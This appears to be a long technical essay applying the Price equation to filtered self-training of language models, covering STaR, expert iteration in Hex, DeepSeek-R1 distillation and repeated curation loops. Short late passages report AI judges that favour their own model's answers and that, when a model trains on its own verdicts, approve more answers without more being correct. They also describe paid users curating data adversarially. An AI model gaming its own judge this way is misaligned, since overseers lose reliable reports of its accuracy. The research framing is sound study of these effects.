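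Yeom and colleagues measured mixed effects of STaR on calibration, although they describe the harm as consistent. On MATH, calibration error rose after STaR in three of six models and fell in the other three. Only one change was large, a rise from 0.093 to 0.273 in Qwen-3-4B. On GSM8K, the same model's error fell from 0.364 to 0.099. These results show that STaR can harm calibration, but they don't establish that it usually does.

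To find where the harm would appear in the Price equation, we need a score for each answer. Let z be the model's confidence minus 1 if the answer is right, and just the confidence if it is wrong. An overconfident model has a positive average z. Suppose a teacher is right 60% of the time and has a confidence of 0.60 in every answer, so its average z is 0. After filtered training, the student is right 65% of the time on the same questions but has a confidence of 0.80, so its average z is +0.15.

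| Accounting | Selection term | Transmission term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-level | −0.40 | +0.55 | +0.15 |
| Realised-change | −0.05 | +0.20 | +0.15 |
| Model-level | 0 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

Every kept answer is correct, but the teacher was only 60% confident in each, so the mean for the kept answers is −0.40. In output-level accounting, the filter therefore appears to reduce overconfidence, and training then raises it by more than the filter lowered it. Realised-change accounting, which Soubki and colleagues use, requires both models to sample their answers, because a greedy teacher gives every alternative zero probability. In this accounting, the selection term is slightly negative because correct answers became more common, and the transmission term is the 0.20 rise in confidence in the same answers.

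The harm falls in the transmission term under all three accountings, even though Yeom and colleagues attribute it to the filter. Their explanation could still be right. If a student trained on a random mixture of right and wrong answers kept its confidence at 0.60, the filter would have caused the increase.

Yeom and colleagues' remedy uses the rejected answers. The student is trained to reproduce only the right answers, but also to judge both right and wrong ones with a "yes" or "no". A wrong answer therefore has zero fitness as an example of reasoning but still affects how the student judges its own answers. On MATH, this method gave a lower calibration error than STaR in the four larger models and a higher one in the two smallest.

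## Expert iteration: search as selection, as transmission or as part of the teacher

STaR improves a model by keeping its right answers. Expert iteration, the earlier method that inspired it, searches ahead in each situation to find a better choice than the model would have made. *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced it for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The search is harder to place in the Price equation than a filter, because it can count as selection, as transmission or as part of the teacher.

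### The loop in Hex

The apprentice is a neural network that gives each legal move a probability without looking ahead. The expert is a tree search, which is far slower but plays better.

1. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches each position, with the apprentice as its guide.
3. A new apprentice trains to predict the results of the searches.
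4. The new apprentice becomes the guide, which makes the expert stronger.

The expert simulates 10,000 games from each position. Each simulation repeatedly takes the move with the highest score until it reaches a position it has not stored, then finishes the game with random moves. Leaving out some refinements, a move's score is

r/n + c√(log N / n) + 100π/(n + 1)

Here n is the number of earlier simulations that tried the move, r is how many of those were won, N is the number that passed through the position, π is the apprentice's probability for the move, and c is a constant. The three parts favour moves that have won, moves that the search has rarely tried, and moves to which the apprentice gives a high probability. If π is 0.5, the apprentice's part is 50 before the first try and 0.05 after 1,000 tries, so simulation results soon outweigh the apprentice's guidance.

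Guided search won 97% of games against plain search with the same number of simulations. Using the network made the search about half as fast, but this slowdown mattered little by comparison, since plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against plain search with the original number.

Anthony and colleagues trained one apprentice to predict the move the search finally chose and another to predict the share of simulations that tried each move (the visit shares). After training on 100,000 positions, the two apprentices failed to predict the chosen move about equally often, in 47.0% and 47.7% of cases. Yet the one trained on visit shares was 50 ± 13 Elo points stronger, where a 50-point lead means winning about 57% of games. Training on visit shares gives a smaller penalty for confusing two moves of similar strength, so it can focus on positions where the choice of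 move matters more.

### Two factors that control progress

According to Anthony and colleagues, progress depends on how much better the expert performs than the apprentice, which limits what a new apprentice can gain in one round, and on how closely the new apprentice matches the expert. In output-level accounting, the performance gap corresponds to the selection differential, and any shortfall in matching corresponds to the training shift.

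The correspondence depends on the trait. The apprentices trained on chosen moves and on visit shares had similar shortfalls in agreement with the search, but not in playing strength. The expert's performance is also not a strict limit on the apprentice's, since a training shift can be positive. After further training, one apprentice won 87 of 162 games against the plain search it had learned from, which is too close to half to show that either was stronger.

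The gap also changes during training. *Policy Gradient Search* (Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues, 2019) compared the network at three stages of one Hex training run with a tree search that used it. The search was stronger by 481 Elo points early in training, 244 about halfway through and 171 at the end. The ratings come from separate tournaments, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that search added less as the network improved.

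### One position, three accounts

Suppose that an apprentice is choosing among three moves, and the trait score is 1 for the second move and 0 for the others.

| Move | Apprentice's probability | Share of search visits | Visit share divided by probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.70 | 2.33 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

A new apprentice trains on the visit shares and then plays the second move with probability 0.62, so the total change is +0.32.

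If moves are the population, the last column is their fitness, which averages 1 over the apprentice's choices. E(wz) is 0.30 × 2.33 = 0.70, and subtracting the original 0.30 gives a selection term of +0.40. Training then loses 0.08, so the transmission term is −0.08.

If networks are the population, one apprentice has one successor, so there is no selection. The whole +0.32 is then transmission, and the search is part of the process that passes one network's tendencies to the next.

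If the teacher is the network together with its search, the +0.40 is a change within the teacher's lifetime. The teacher initially favours the first move, learns from 10,000 simulated games that the second is better, and passes this on with a loss of 0.08.

| What counts as the parent | Search | Training | Change between networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move | +0.40, selection | −0.08, transmission | +0.32 |
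| The network | Part of transmission | Part of transmission | +0.32, transmission |
| The network and its search | +0.40, change during the teacher's lifetime | −0.08, transmission | +0.32 |

The developer's choice of training target also affects the figures. If the new apprentice had trained only on the chosen move, the target for the second move would have been 1 instead of 0.70. The selection term would then be +0.70, and if the new apprentice still played the move 62% of the time, the transmission term would be −0.38.

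Expert iteration gives every sampled position a target, whether or not the apprentice would have played well there. It therefore has no selection between positions, unlike STaR, which drops the questions its model can't answer.

### Whether search only reweights moves

Filtering the apprentice's own moves could produce the same visit shares. The filter would keep every sample of the second move, 17% of the first and 21% of the third, for an overall acceptance rate of 43%. A new apprentice would receive the same training data either way, so in this example the search only reweights moves that the apprentice could already make.

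However, the filter's designer would need to know those keep probabilities, which can't be derived from the apprentice's own probabilities. The search computes them by playing games to the end under the rules of Hex. A correctness checker for mathematics also adds outside information, but someone has to supply the known answers.

Filtering also becomes impractical when the apprentice rarely makes the right choice. If the apprentice gave a move a probability of 0.001 and the search gave it 70% of its visits, a filter would keep only about one sample in 700. A winning line of ten moves, each with a probability of 0.1, would appear about once in ten billion samples. A tree search can reach such a line because it gathers evidence about one move at a time, then concentrates on the promising ones. The score used by Anthony and colleagues also ensures that the search tries every move in the starting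 position at least once. So the search can supply moves that no practical filter of the apprentice's own samples would, even though the apprentice gives every legal move some probability.

Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, used the Price equation to separate selection from transmission in genetic algorithms, which evolve a population of candidate solutions. Selection reweights the existing candidates. The transmission function gives the probability that a pair of parents produces each possible offspring through operations such as mutation and recombination.

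Holland's Schema Theorem, a well-known result about these algorithms, states roughly that patterns found in above-average candidates spread if the operators don't disrupt them too often. Altenberg showed that the theorem doesn't imply that the algorithm is finding better solutions. In one example, a single candidate, the "needle", has high fitness, and all the others, the "hay", have the same low fitness.

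Suppose one candidate in 100 is a needle with a fitness of 10, and the others are hay with a fitness of 1. Selection raises the needle's share from 1% to 9.2%. If recombination then turns nine tenths of the needle's offspring into hay, and hay never produces a needle, the share ends at 0.9%. The selection term is +8.2 percentage points and the transmission term is −8.3, so the algorithm finds nothing new even though selection works as intended.

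To produce better candidates more often than random search, the operators need some built-in "knowledge" of what makes a candidate fit, such as a tendency for good parents to have good offspring. Altenberg calls this knowledge the source of a genetic algorithm's power. In Hex, the apprentice provides it by steering the simulations toward plausible moves. The win rates of 97% and 56% suggest that this guidance helped far more than doubling the number of simulations.

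The apprentice's guidance affects which moves the search explores, but the Price equation for a single round doesn't show this contribution separately. It includes only the resulting visit shares, as part of the +0.40.

### Where the teacher ends

Biology offers some support for treating search as part of the teacher. *The Design of Adaptive Systems* (Frank, 1997) applies the Price equation to trial-and-error learning within an organism or colony. In a honeybee colony, scouts look for flowers partly at random, and returning bees dance to recruit others to good patches. Visits to good patches multiply and visits to poor ones die out, which is selection inside the colony. Frank treats the rules for producing and choosing options as traits of the colony, which evolve through selection among colonies. By analogy, the score formula and the number of simulations are traits of the teacher, and selection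 among moves happens inside it.

*Policy Gradient Search* makes this view more natural because its search changes the network itself. During a game, the program adjusts some of the network's weights after simulated play, then restores the original weights before the next game. What the network learned during the game reaches its successor only through the recorded visit shares.

Wherever a developer draws the boundary, they should compare parent and offspring at the same stage. Suppose a search guided by the new apprentice gives the second move 85% of its visits. The change from the old network to the new one is then +0.32 without search and 0.85 − 0.70 = +0.15 with search. The −0.08 compares the old network with search to the new one without it. It is a valid step in the account, but a developer who reported it as the change between generations would wrongly conclude that the second move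 had become less common.

Reasoning models raise the same question because they write a long trace before answering, in which they often try an approach and abandon it. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent during the training of R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone. In one mathematical trace that DeepSeek used as training data, the model considers two pairs of factors and rejects one because it would make a positive number equal zero.

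If the output is the whole trace, a filter that keeps the trace also keeps the rejected attempt inside it, and the student learns to write that attempt along with the rest. If the output is only the final answer, drafting is part of the teacher, as search is in Hex.

Suppose the teacher in the running example writes first drafts that are cautious 25% of the time and revises them into final answers that are cautious 40% of the time. As before, filtering raises the cautious share to 0.571, and training then lowers it to 0.52. Measured from the drafts, the total change is +0.15 + 0.171 − 0.051 = +0.27. The +0.15 is selection if the teacher chooses among drafts and transmission if it rewrites them. This total compares the teacher's drafts with the student's final answers. The change from the teacher's final answers to the student's is still +0.12.

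A Hex apprentice learns the result of a search but not how to search, so the program has to run a new search in every round. A student trained on full traces can also learn how to search. Slinko and colleagues show the student faulty steps without training it to write them. Those steps have zero fitness as things to copy, but they still influence what the student learns to write next.

### Distilling DeepSeek-R1

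DeepSeek used rejection sampling at two points in the process that produced its smaller, distilled models. *DeepSeek-R1* describes each step in enough detail to place it in output-level accounting.

| Step | What DeepSeek did | Place in the account |
|---|---|---|
| First filter | Sampled several traces per prompt from R1-Zero and kept readable ones with right answers | Selection |
| Rewriting | Had people and another model, DeepSeek-V3, put traces into a conversational style | Transmission |
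| Human check | Had people verify the rewritten traces | Selection, if they discarded any |
| New teacher | Trained a base model on these traces, then used reinforcement learning | Creates the teacher for the next filter |
| Second filter | Sampled several answers per prompt from the new teacher and kept about 600,000 right ones | Selection |
| Added data | Added about 200,000 samples on subjects such as writing and translation | Data with no ancestor among the new teacher's answers |
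| Distillation | Trained six Qwen and Llama models on the combined data | Training shift |

The same trait can change through both selection and transmission. R1-Zero sometimes mixed languages within a trace, so DeepSeek filtered out mixed-language traces and also prompted DeepSeek-V3 to translate traces into the language of the question. Suppose that 30 of 100 correct traces mix languages, the filter discards 20, and DeepSeek-V3 translates the other 10. Filtering lowers the share of mixed-language traces from 0.30 to 10/80 = 0.125, a selection term of −0.175. Translation then lowers it to 0, a transmission term of −0.125.

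The added general-purpose data makes up 22% of the training set's samples but only about 6% of its tokens, because the mathematical and coding traces are much longer. Since students learn token by token, 6% may be closer to the data's overall influence. The data could still matter more than that for how a student answers everyday questions.

In terms of data, the distilled models are closer to R1's siblings than to its offspring. Their reasoning data came from an intermediate model, and R1 was trained on the same 800,000 samples, then given more reinforcement learning. A developer who treated the finished R1 as the teacher would calculate the wrong selection differential, because the filter never processed R1's answers.

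DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn as well from its own attempts as from a stronger teacher. According to *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6% of problems from AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on its own answers solved 47.0%. This result suggests that a stronger teacher can supply reasoning that a small model would seldom produce for a filter to keep, although reinforcement learning is not the same as filtering.

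Filtering can still matter a lot when a model learns from itself. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports an experiment much like the random-subset control, in which GLM-4.6 trained on 1,181 of its own records of long tasks. Its average score on five benchmarks was 0.421 with rejection sampling and 0.205 without it, although almost half of the difference came from one benchmark. The unfiltered version did worse than GLM-4.6 before training. An ideal student of its own unfiltered outputs would not change, so the decline suggests a harmful training shift.

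Later developers have changed both the filter and the direction of learning. In *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0*, the filter uses a language model to check the reasoning for coherence and repetition, and the filter also favours questions on which the surviving answers agree. Favouring agreement adds selection between questions, and checking for repetition could select against traces with many abandoned drafts.

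*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes on-policy distillation, in which the student generates the outputs and learns to match the probabilities that specialist teachers assign to them. There are no teacher outputs to filter, so output-level accounting in its usual form doesn't apply. In one respect this is closer to the Hex method than rejection sampling is, because the learner produces the situations and a stronger model provides the targets.

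### How the name came to mean sample-and-filter

In work on language models, "expert iteration" now often refers to a loop with no tree search. *Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez and colleagues, 2025) cites the Hex paper for the term, but its version samples 64 answers to each problem, removes duplicates and wrong answers, and trains the base model on the rest. This can be repeated with the trained model as the next teacher. The paper describes expert iteration in general as repeatedly training a model on its own correct samples, and lists STaR as an example.

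The original definition partly supports the broader use, since Anthony and colleagues require an expert that improves on the apprentice and allow for simpler searches than the one they used in Hex. A model that makes 64 attempts and has a checker pick out the right ones will outperform the same model with one attempt. But this "expert" can only choose among finished answers. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 64 samples have about a 6% chance of including a right answer, and the failed samples don't guide the later ones.

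Zhao and colleagues found that their version of expert iteration consistently did worse than PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO usually made a model write almost all its solutions in the format of a single dataset from its original training, whereas expert iteration caused only a mild shift toward one format. They think this is because each round restarts from the base model.

Removing duplicates could also have contributed. Suppose 40 of the 64 answers are right, and 30 of those are identical while the other 10 are all different. The filter keeps 11 answers, so the most common solution falls from 75% of the right answers to 9% of those kept. A format in which the model often writes exactly the same solution would therefore lose share to more varied formats.

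## Repeated rounds of filtering and training

Developers usually run filtered training for several rounds. After one round, the choice of accounting affects only how a developer describes the change. Over many rounds, it also affects what the developer expects to happen next, because selection weakens as a model's answers become more alike, while a bias in training may not weaken.

### The same filter, round after round

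The filter in the running example keeps half of the cautious answers and a quarter of the others. Suppose at first that every student copies its training set perfectly. Each round doubles the ratio of cautious answers to others, from 2:3 to 4:3, 8:3, 16:3 and 32:3. The cautious share rises from 0.40 to 0.57, 0.73, 0.84 and 0.91. The filter stays the same, but the gain per round shrinks from +0.171 in the first round to +0.072 in the fourth.

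If a teacher's cautious share is p, the kept mean is 2p/(1 + p), and the selection differential is

p(1 − p)/(1 + p)

The numerator is the variance of caution among the teacher's answers. It is zero when none or all of them are cautious, because filtering then can't change the cautious share. The filter's effect is largest when p is 0.414, so the first round, at 0.40, produces nearly the maximum gain. A developer who expected a gain of 0.171 every round would forecast a cautious share above 1 after four rounds.

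Unlike filtering, a transmission bias can change the share of cautious answers even when the answers don't vary. Suppose that students copy perfectly except that training drops the warning from 5% of the answers that should have one. If every answer is cautious, the filter has no effect, but training still lowers the share to 0.95. Over many rounds, the share settles at 0.90, where the filter's gain offsets this loss. Similarly, if a teacher never gives warnings, an editor who adds one to a tenth of its answers raises the share to 0.10 in one round. The editor's effect shrinks only as fewer answers lack a warning.

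If training restarts from the original model each round, a student's score under the 0.7 rule is 0.7 times the kept mean plus 0.3 times the original model's score of 0.40.

| Round | Teacher | Kept mean | Selection term | Transmission term | Student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.400 | 0.571 | +0.171 | −0.051 | 0.520 |
| 2 | 0.520 | 0.684 | +0.164 | −0.085 | 0.599 |
| 3 | 0.599 | 0.749 | +0.150 | −0.105 | 0.644 |
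| 4 | 0.644 | 0.784 | +0.139 | −0.115 | 0.669 |
| Eventually | 0.693 | 0.819 | +0.126 | −0.126 | 0.693 |

The selection term shrinks while the transmission term grows, because the original model's pull is stronger when the training set differs more from its usual outputs. The cautious share settles at 0.693, where the two terms cancel.

### The balance condition

Frank's general condition for such a resting point is that selection equals minus transmission. The classic example is a harmful gene variant that mutation keeps creating and selection keeps removing. If mutation turns a fraction μ of normal copies into harmful ones each generation, and the harmful variant reduces fitness by a fraction s, its frequency settles at about μ/s. With a mutation rate of 1 in 100,000 and a 1% reduction in fitness, the frequency is about 1 in 1,000.

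Selection's advantage over the opposing force shrinks as the two approach balance. In the gene example, selection is 100 times as strong as mutation when a tenth of the gene copies are harmful, but the two are equal when 1 in 1,000 are. In the running example, selection is 3.3 times the size of transmission in the first round, 1.2 times in the fourth and eventually the same size. This weakens the earlier argument that answers are a better evolutionary unit than models, which relied on selection among answers being several times stronger than the training shift in the first round.

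A balance also preserves variation. At 0.693, the variance of caution is 0.693 × 0.307 = 0.213, slightly below the original 0.24. With perfect copying, the variance falls to 0.078 after four rounds and continues towards zero.

### Forecasts from each accounting

At the resting point, output-level accounting gives terms of +0.126 and −0.126. Model-level accounting gives two zeros, because there is one teacher and its student has the same score. Realised-change accounting also gives two zeros, because the student is as likely as the teacher to write each kind of answer. If the developer then switched off the filter, the next three students would score 0.605, 0.544 and 0.501, and the score would keep falling towards 0.40. A developer who took the zeros to mean that nothing was acting on the model might not expect this fall.

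The developer might instead keep the filter but no longer start each student from the original model. If each student started as a copy of its teacher and moved 70% of the way to the kept mean, the next two students would score 0.781 and 0.848, and the share would approach 1.

| Change at the resting point | Forecast from the two zeros | Forecast from dropping one output-level term | Next student under the training rule | Eventual share |
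|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the filter | 0.693 | 0.567 | 0.605 | 0.40 |
| Start each student from its teacher | 0.693 | 0.819 | 0.781 | 1 |
| Do both | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |

The output-level terms give the right direction in each case but not the right size. The −0.126 is 0.3 × (0.40 − 0.819), so part of it comes from the filter raising the kept mean. Without the filter, the original model's pull would be 0.3 × (0.40 − 0.693) = −0.088. The developer needs a training rule to forecast the size, and experiments such as the random-subset control can help estimate that rule.

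Model-level accounting is still valid here, and both forces would appear in the transmission term of the nested Price equation. But you can't tell from the total alone whether two forces are cancelling out, as with the plateau in DarwinTunes.

### An experiment with a selecting judge

In a small July 2026 experiment, a researcher tested how well output-level measurements predict changes in a model's values. The researcher fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, to favour risky gambles or to write insecure code. In each round, a model wrote six answers to each prompt. A judge compared each answer with an alternative and kept the two it preferred, and the model then trained on those.

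Separate prompts measured the value after every round. For gambling, the score was the share of answers in which the model chose the risky option. For insecure code, the model answered three fixed questions about its coding habits, and its frozen base model rated the answers from 0 to 1.

The simplest forecast was that a model's next score would equal the mean score of the kept outputs. Over 340 rounds, this forecast's average error was 0.081, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. The training shift was therefore usually fairly small, and these loops were closer to perfect copying than to the 0.7 rule.

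The researcher also tried to predict the selection differential from two quantities. Spread is the standard deviation of the value scores among the six answers to a prompt, and agreement is the correlation between those scores and the judge's preferences. Across 367 rounds, spread multiplied by agreement accounted for 80% of the variation in the selection differential (R² = 0.80).

The researcher forecast whole runs by applying the rule repeatedly, keeping the spread, agreement and mix of answers at their first-round values. The average error for the final score was 0.118, compared with 0.431 for a forecast of no change. Most of the change in score came in the first rounds, and the score then levelled off, as we would expect if the answers were becoming more alike.

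Adding random noise at each step produced simulated runs much like the real ones. The simulated runs reversed direction 1.22 times on average, compared with 1.20 for the real runs, and the standard deviation of final scores was 0.387, compared with 0.370. The simulated 80% ranges contained 89% of the real final scores, so the ranges were slightly too wide.

Two interventions tested whether a developer could steer the process. In one run, the six answers had become so similar that the value was stuck. Adding answers from the base model restored the spread, and the judge's preferences moved the value again. In another run, risk-taking had risen almost to its maximum when the researcher replaced the judge with a rule that always selected the least risky answer. This set agreement to −1, and risk-taking fell. Each intervention was tried in a single run, so these results are only suggestive.

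The loops were short, and the researcher studied only two small models and two values. Most of the remaining forecast error came from changes in agreement. A judge's preferences may track risk closely in one set of answers and hardly at all in the next, even if the judge stays the same. In one group of runs that differed only in random seed, such changes raised some scores and lowered others, which no one could have forecast from the first round.

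### Why the forecast needs no constant

Breeders calculate a selection differential by multiplying spread, agreement and selection intensity. The intensity is how many standard deviations above average the selected group would be if the judge ranked candidates perfectly by the trait. Among six values drawn from a bell curve, the highest is on average 1.27 standard deviations above the mean and the second highest is 0.64. Keeping two of six therefore gives an intensity of about 0.95, which is close enough to 1 to leave out of the product.

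Other loops would need the constant, which is the selection intensity. Keeping only the best of six answers gives an intensity of 1.27, and keeping the best three of six gives 0.70. In the first round of the running example, the spread is 0.490 and the probability of keeping an answer correlates perfectly with its caution, but the selection differential is only 0.171. The intensity is therefore 0.35, because the filter keeps many incautious answers and discards many cautious ones.

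The figure of 0.95 is also only an average when answers score either 0 or 1, as they did for gambling. Suppose five of six answers are risky and a judge with an agreement of 1 keeps two of them. Multiplying spread by agreement gives a predicted rise of 0.37, but the share of risky answers can rise by only 0.17, from 0.83 to 1. If only two of the six answers are risky, the predicted rise is 0.47 and the actual rise is 0.67.

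### Reward and its variance

Two years earlier, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general result about the loss of variation. In their loop, a model produces K candidates, a user picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The user chooses each candidate with a probability proportional to v, the exponential of its reward. If the next model copies the picks perfectly, then

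new average of v ≥ old average of v + [(K − 1)/K] × Var(v)/v_max

where v_max is the highest value of v that the first model can reach. The average keeps rising towards that maximum, and the variance falls to zero.

When K is very large, we can derive the same relationship from the Price equation. Fitness is then proportional to v, and if v is also the trait, the selection term is Cov(v, v)/v̄, the variance of v divided by its mean. Ferbach and colleagues divide by the maximum of v, which is at least as large as the mean, so their formula gives a lower bound on the gain. Setting v to 2 for cautious answers and 1 for others matches the running example's filter. The mean is 1.4 and the variance 0.24, so the exact gain is 0.171 and the lower bound is 0.12. The cautious share rises from 0.40 to 0.571 when K is very large, but only to 0.48 with two candidates per choice.

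Repeated filtering and training eventually leaves only the highest-reward outputs, in the same relative proportions as in the starting model. The starting model therefore limits what filtering can achieve, even after unlimited rounds.

In another version, part of each training set comes from real data or from the original model. If that part were 30% and came from the running example's first teacher, perfect copying would give the same scores as the 0.7 rule. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average reward still ends up above its starting level, but the guaranteed rise is small. In the running example it is about 0.008, whereas the actual rise is 0.12 after one round and 0.293 eventually.

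They illustrated these results with an image generator trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator came to produce almost only aeroplanes. When the reward was the classifier's confidence in any class, the ten classes became increasingly unequal, although the reward favoured none of them explicitly. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the ones it was more confident about spread as hitchhiking traits. Mixing in real pictures kept the classes roughly equal while the reward still rose.

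### Users who disagree or change their minds

These theorems assume that all users share one fixed preference. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (Wei and Zhang, 2025) considers a loop in which a rival company pays some users to choose badly. Its version of the theorem adds a covariance between honest and malicious users' rewards. If this covariance is negative, it can cancel the gain from the variance, and adding real data is not a sufficient defence.

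In the running example, suppose some reviewers reverse the filter's two-to-one preference, and each group of reviewers supplies a fixed share of the training set. With perfect copying, if the reviewers with the reversed preference supply a quarter of the training set, the cautious share still approaches 1, but more slowly. If they supply 40%, the cautious share settles at 0.80. Both kinds of answer survive in this second case because each group's preference has more effect when the answers it favours are rare.

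*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of disagreement as a benefit. Each selection in its model uses one of two reward functions, chosen at random. The paper proves that if the two favour sufficiently different outputs, both kinds of output survive without any real data. As the preferences become stronger, the final mix approaches the proportions in which the two rewards are used. If the reviewers in the running example had ten-to-one preferences, the cautious share would settle at 62%, close to the 60% of the training set that comes from reviewers who favour caution. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) studies mixed preferences together with real data and proves further results on when such loops converge.

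Preferences can also shift in response to the model. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), users gradually come to like whatever the model tends to produce. An output with a large enough early lead eventually becomes the only one the model produces if there is no outside data, but with enough outside data the loop reaches the same end point wherever it starts.

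A simplified version of the running example shows both outcomes. Suppose reviewers prefer whichever kind of answer is currently more common, by two to one. With perfect copying, a teacher that starts at 0.40 falls to 0.25, 0.14 and 0.08 over three rounds, while one that starts at 0.60 rises to 0.75, 0.86 and 0.92. If 30% of each training set comes from the original 0.40 teacher, runs still end at either 0.20 or 0.69. If 75% comes from the original teacher, every run ends at 0.35.

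Output-level accounting correctly describes each round of these loops using that round's keep probabilities. But a forecast that holds the first round's preferences fixed would predict that the teacher at 0.40 keeps declining, even if a burst of outside data had just made cautious answers the majority.

### A judge copied from the model

Developers increasingly use a model to judge its own answers. If each new model also judges the next round of answers, it inherits both the fitness function and the habits that function acts on. The judging standards are then a second trait, and training on the selected answers may change them even if nobody intended that.

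In *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simple case in which an answer's reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it. Each round of training with this reward raises every answer's probability to a power greater than 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a model has only two answers to a prompt, a cautious one with a probability of 0.40 and another with 0.60. If the power is 2, the cautious answer's probability falls to 0.31 after one round, 0.16 after two and 0.04 after three, even if it is the better answer.

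Fu and colleagues prove that the harm from a poor starting model fades exponentially over repeated rounds. In their analysis, a poor starting model is one that assigns low probability to its own most likely answer. Repeated rounds raise that probability, but in the two-answer example, the starting model still determines which answer ends up more likely.

A judge might also favour its own style. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models in several languages, compared judges with human raters and with six unrelated judges. Most judges showed an extra preference for answers from their own model or model family. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much of the self-preference in earlier studies reflected poor judgement on difficult questions. Controlling for the judge's quality reduced measured self-preference by 99% on a set of mathematics problems, but on MMLU,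 a broad multiple-choice test, self-preference remained statistically significant for seven of 11 models.

Even a judge without favouritism may reward answers that only look right. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that training a model on its own verdicts could raise the share of answers it approved from 0.72 to 0.94 while accuracy stayed near 0.20. The theorem about rising reward applies only to the reward the judge uses.

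*J-Zero* (2026) trains the judge along with the model, using a method meant to avoid reinforcing the judge's biases. The labels for training the judge are based on how the answers were produced, not on the judge's own verdicts. For example, an improved answer is ranked above the same model's first attempt.

### The learner's prior

In the accounts so far, the filter determines the direction of change unless something opposes it. Research on iterated learning, in which each learner learns from the previous learner's output, gives a larger role to the learner's prior, which is what it tends to believe before it sees any data. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) describes a result for chains of ideal Bayesian learners with the same prior. If each learner draws its answers at random from its updated beliefs, the chain's answers eventually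 reflect the prior, whatever the first learner saw.

The 0.7 rule behaves the same way with a random filter. If the first teacher has a cautious share of 0.90, the share falls to 0.75 after one round and 0.645 after two, and continues towards the original model's 0.40. Selection has no systematic effect, and the prior affects the share through transmission.

*Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) extends the theory to filtered loops. Its learners act on the single most probable hypothesis instead of drawing one at random, so the chain moves to a peak of the prior and exaggerates existing tendencies. A filter rules out some hypotheses, and the prior determines which of the remaining ones the chain settles on. In Ferbach and colleagues' theorem, these roles are almost reversed, since the starting model only supplies the candidates and the filter selects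 among them.

The two views differ mainly in whether each learner starts with the same prior. In the running example, the filter eventually determines the outcome if every student starts from its teacher, but the original model also matters if every student restarts from it. Then, lowering the original model's rate of cautious answers from 40% to 20% lowers the resting point from 0.693 to 0.566. Keeping the rate at 40% but using a filter that favours caution four to one instead of two to one raises the resting point to 0.772. Even a filter that keeps only cautious answers can't raise it above 0.82.

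In one of Ren and colleagues' experiments, the effect of language models' prior persisted despite a filter. The models repeatedly invented acronyms after seeing examples from earlier rounds in their prompts. They preferred acronyms that were common words, which the experimenters called easy. Without a filter, the share of easy acronyms ended between 44% and 98%, depending on the starting examples. With a filter that passed on only hard acronyms, the share still ended between 22% and 50%, so the models were reintroducing easy ones. In four of the five filtered settings, the final share was at least as high as the starting share.

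The filter can also be changed to counteract a known bias. In another experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model was trained repeatedly on another model's judgements of its answers, and the answers grew longer. Telling the judge to prefer concise answers slowed this growth while keeping the answers helpful, but a stronger instruction made them less helpful.

In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) tested the theory by training ten generations of models, each starting from the same base model and learning from the previous generation's text. Without a filter, the share of regular English verb forms rose from 0.62 to 0.87, as the models replaced rarer irregular forms such as "wrung" with regular ones. This drift must have come from generating the text and learning from it, since nobody was selecting passages. When they kept only the 70% of passages that another model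 rated most useful, the share rose only to 0.71.

Not every trait moved steadily in one direction. Guo and colleagues also scored how consistently sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. Without a filter, the score rose from 0.41 to 0.47 over three generations, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth. Ren and colleagues' theory predicts steady amplification, so it does not explain this reversal. Keeping a random 70% of passages made little difference, and the final score was 0.33. With the quality filter, it was 0.48. A developer who measured only the first three generations would have seen similar gains with and without the quality filter, and might have concluded that it was unnecessary.

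A bias in transmission can continue even when variety is preserved. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Amplification*, found that models trained repeatedly on generated text kept becoming more biased even when countermeasures reduced model collapse, the loss of quality and diversity. The two problems were associated with different sets of neurons, which suggests that they have separate causes.
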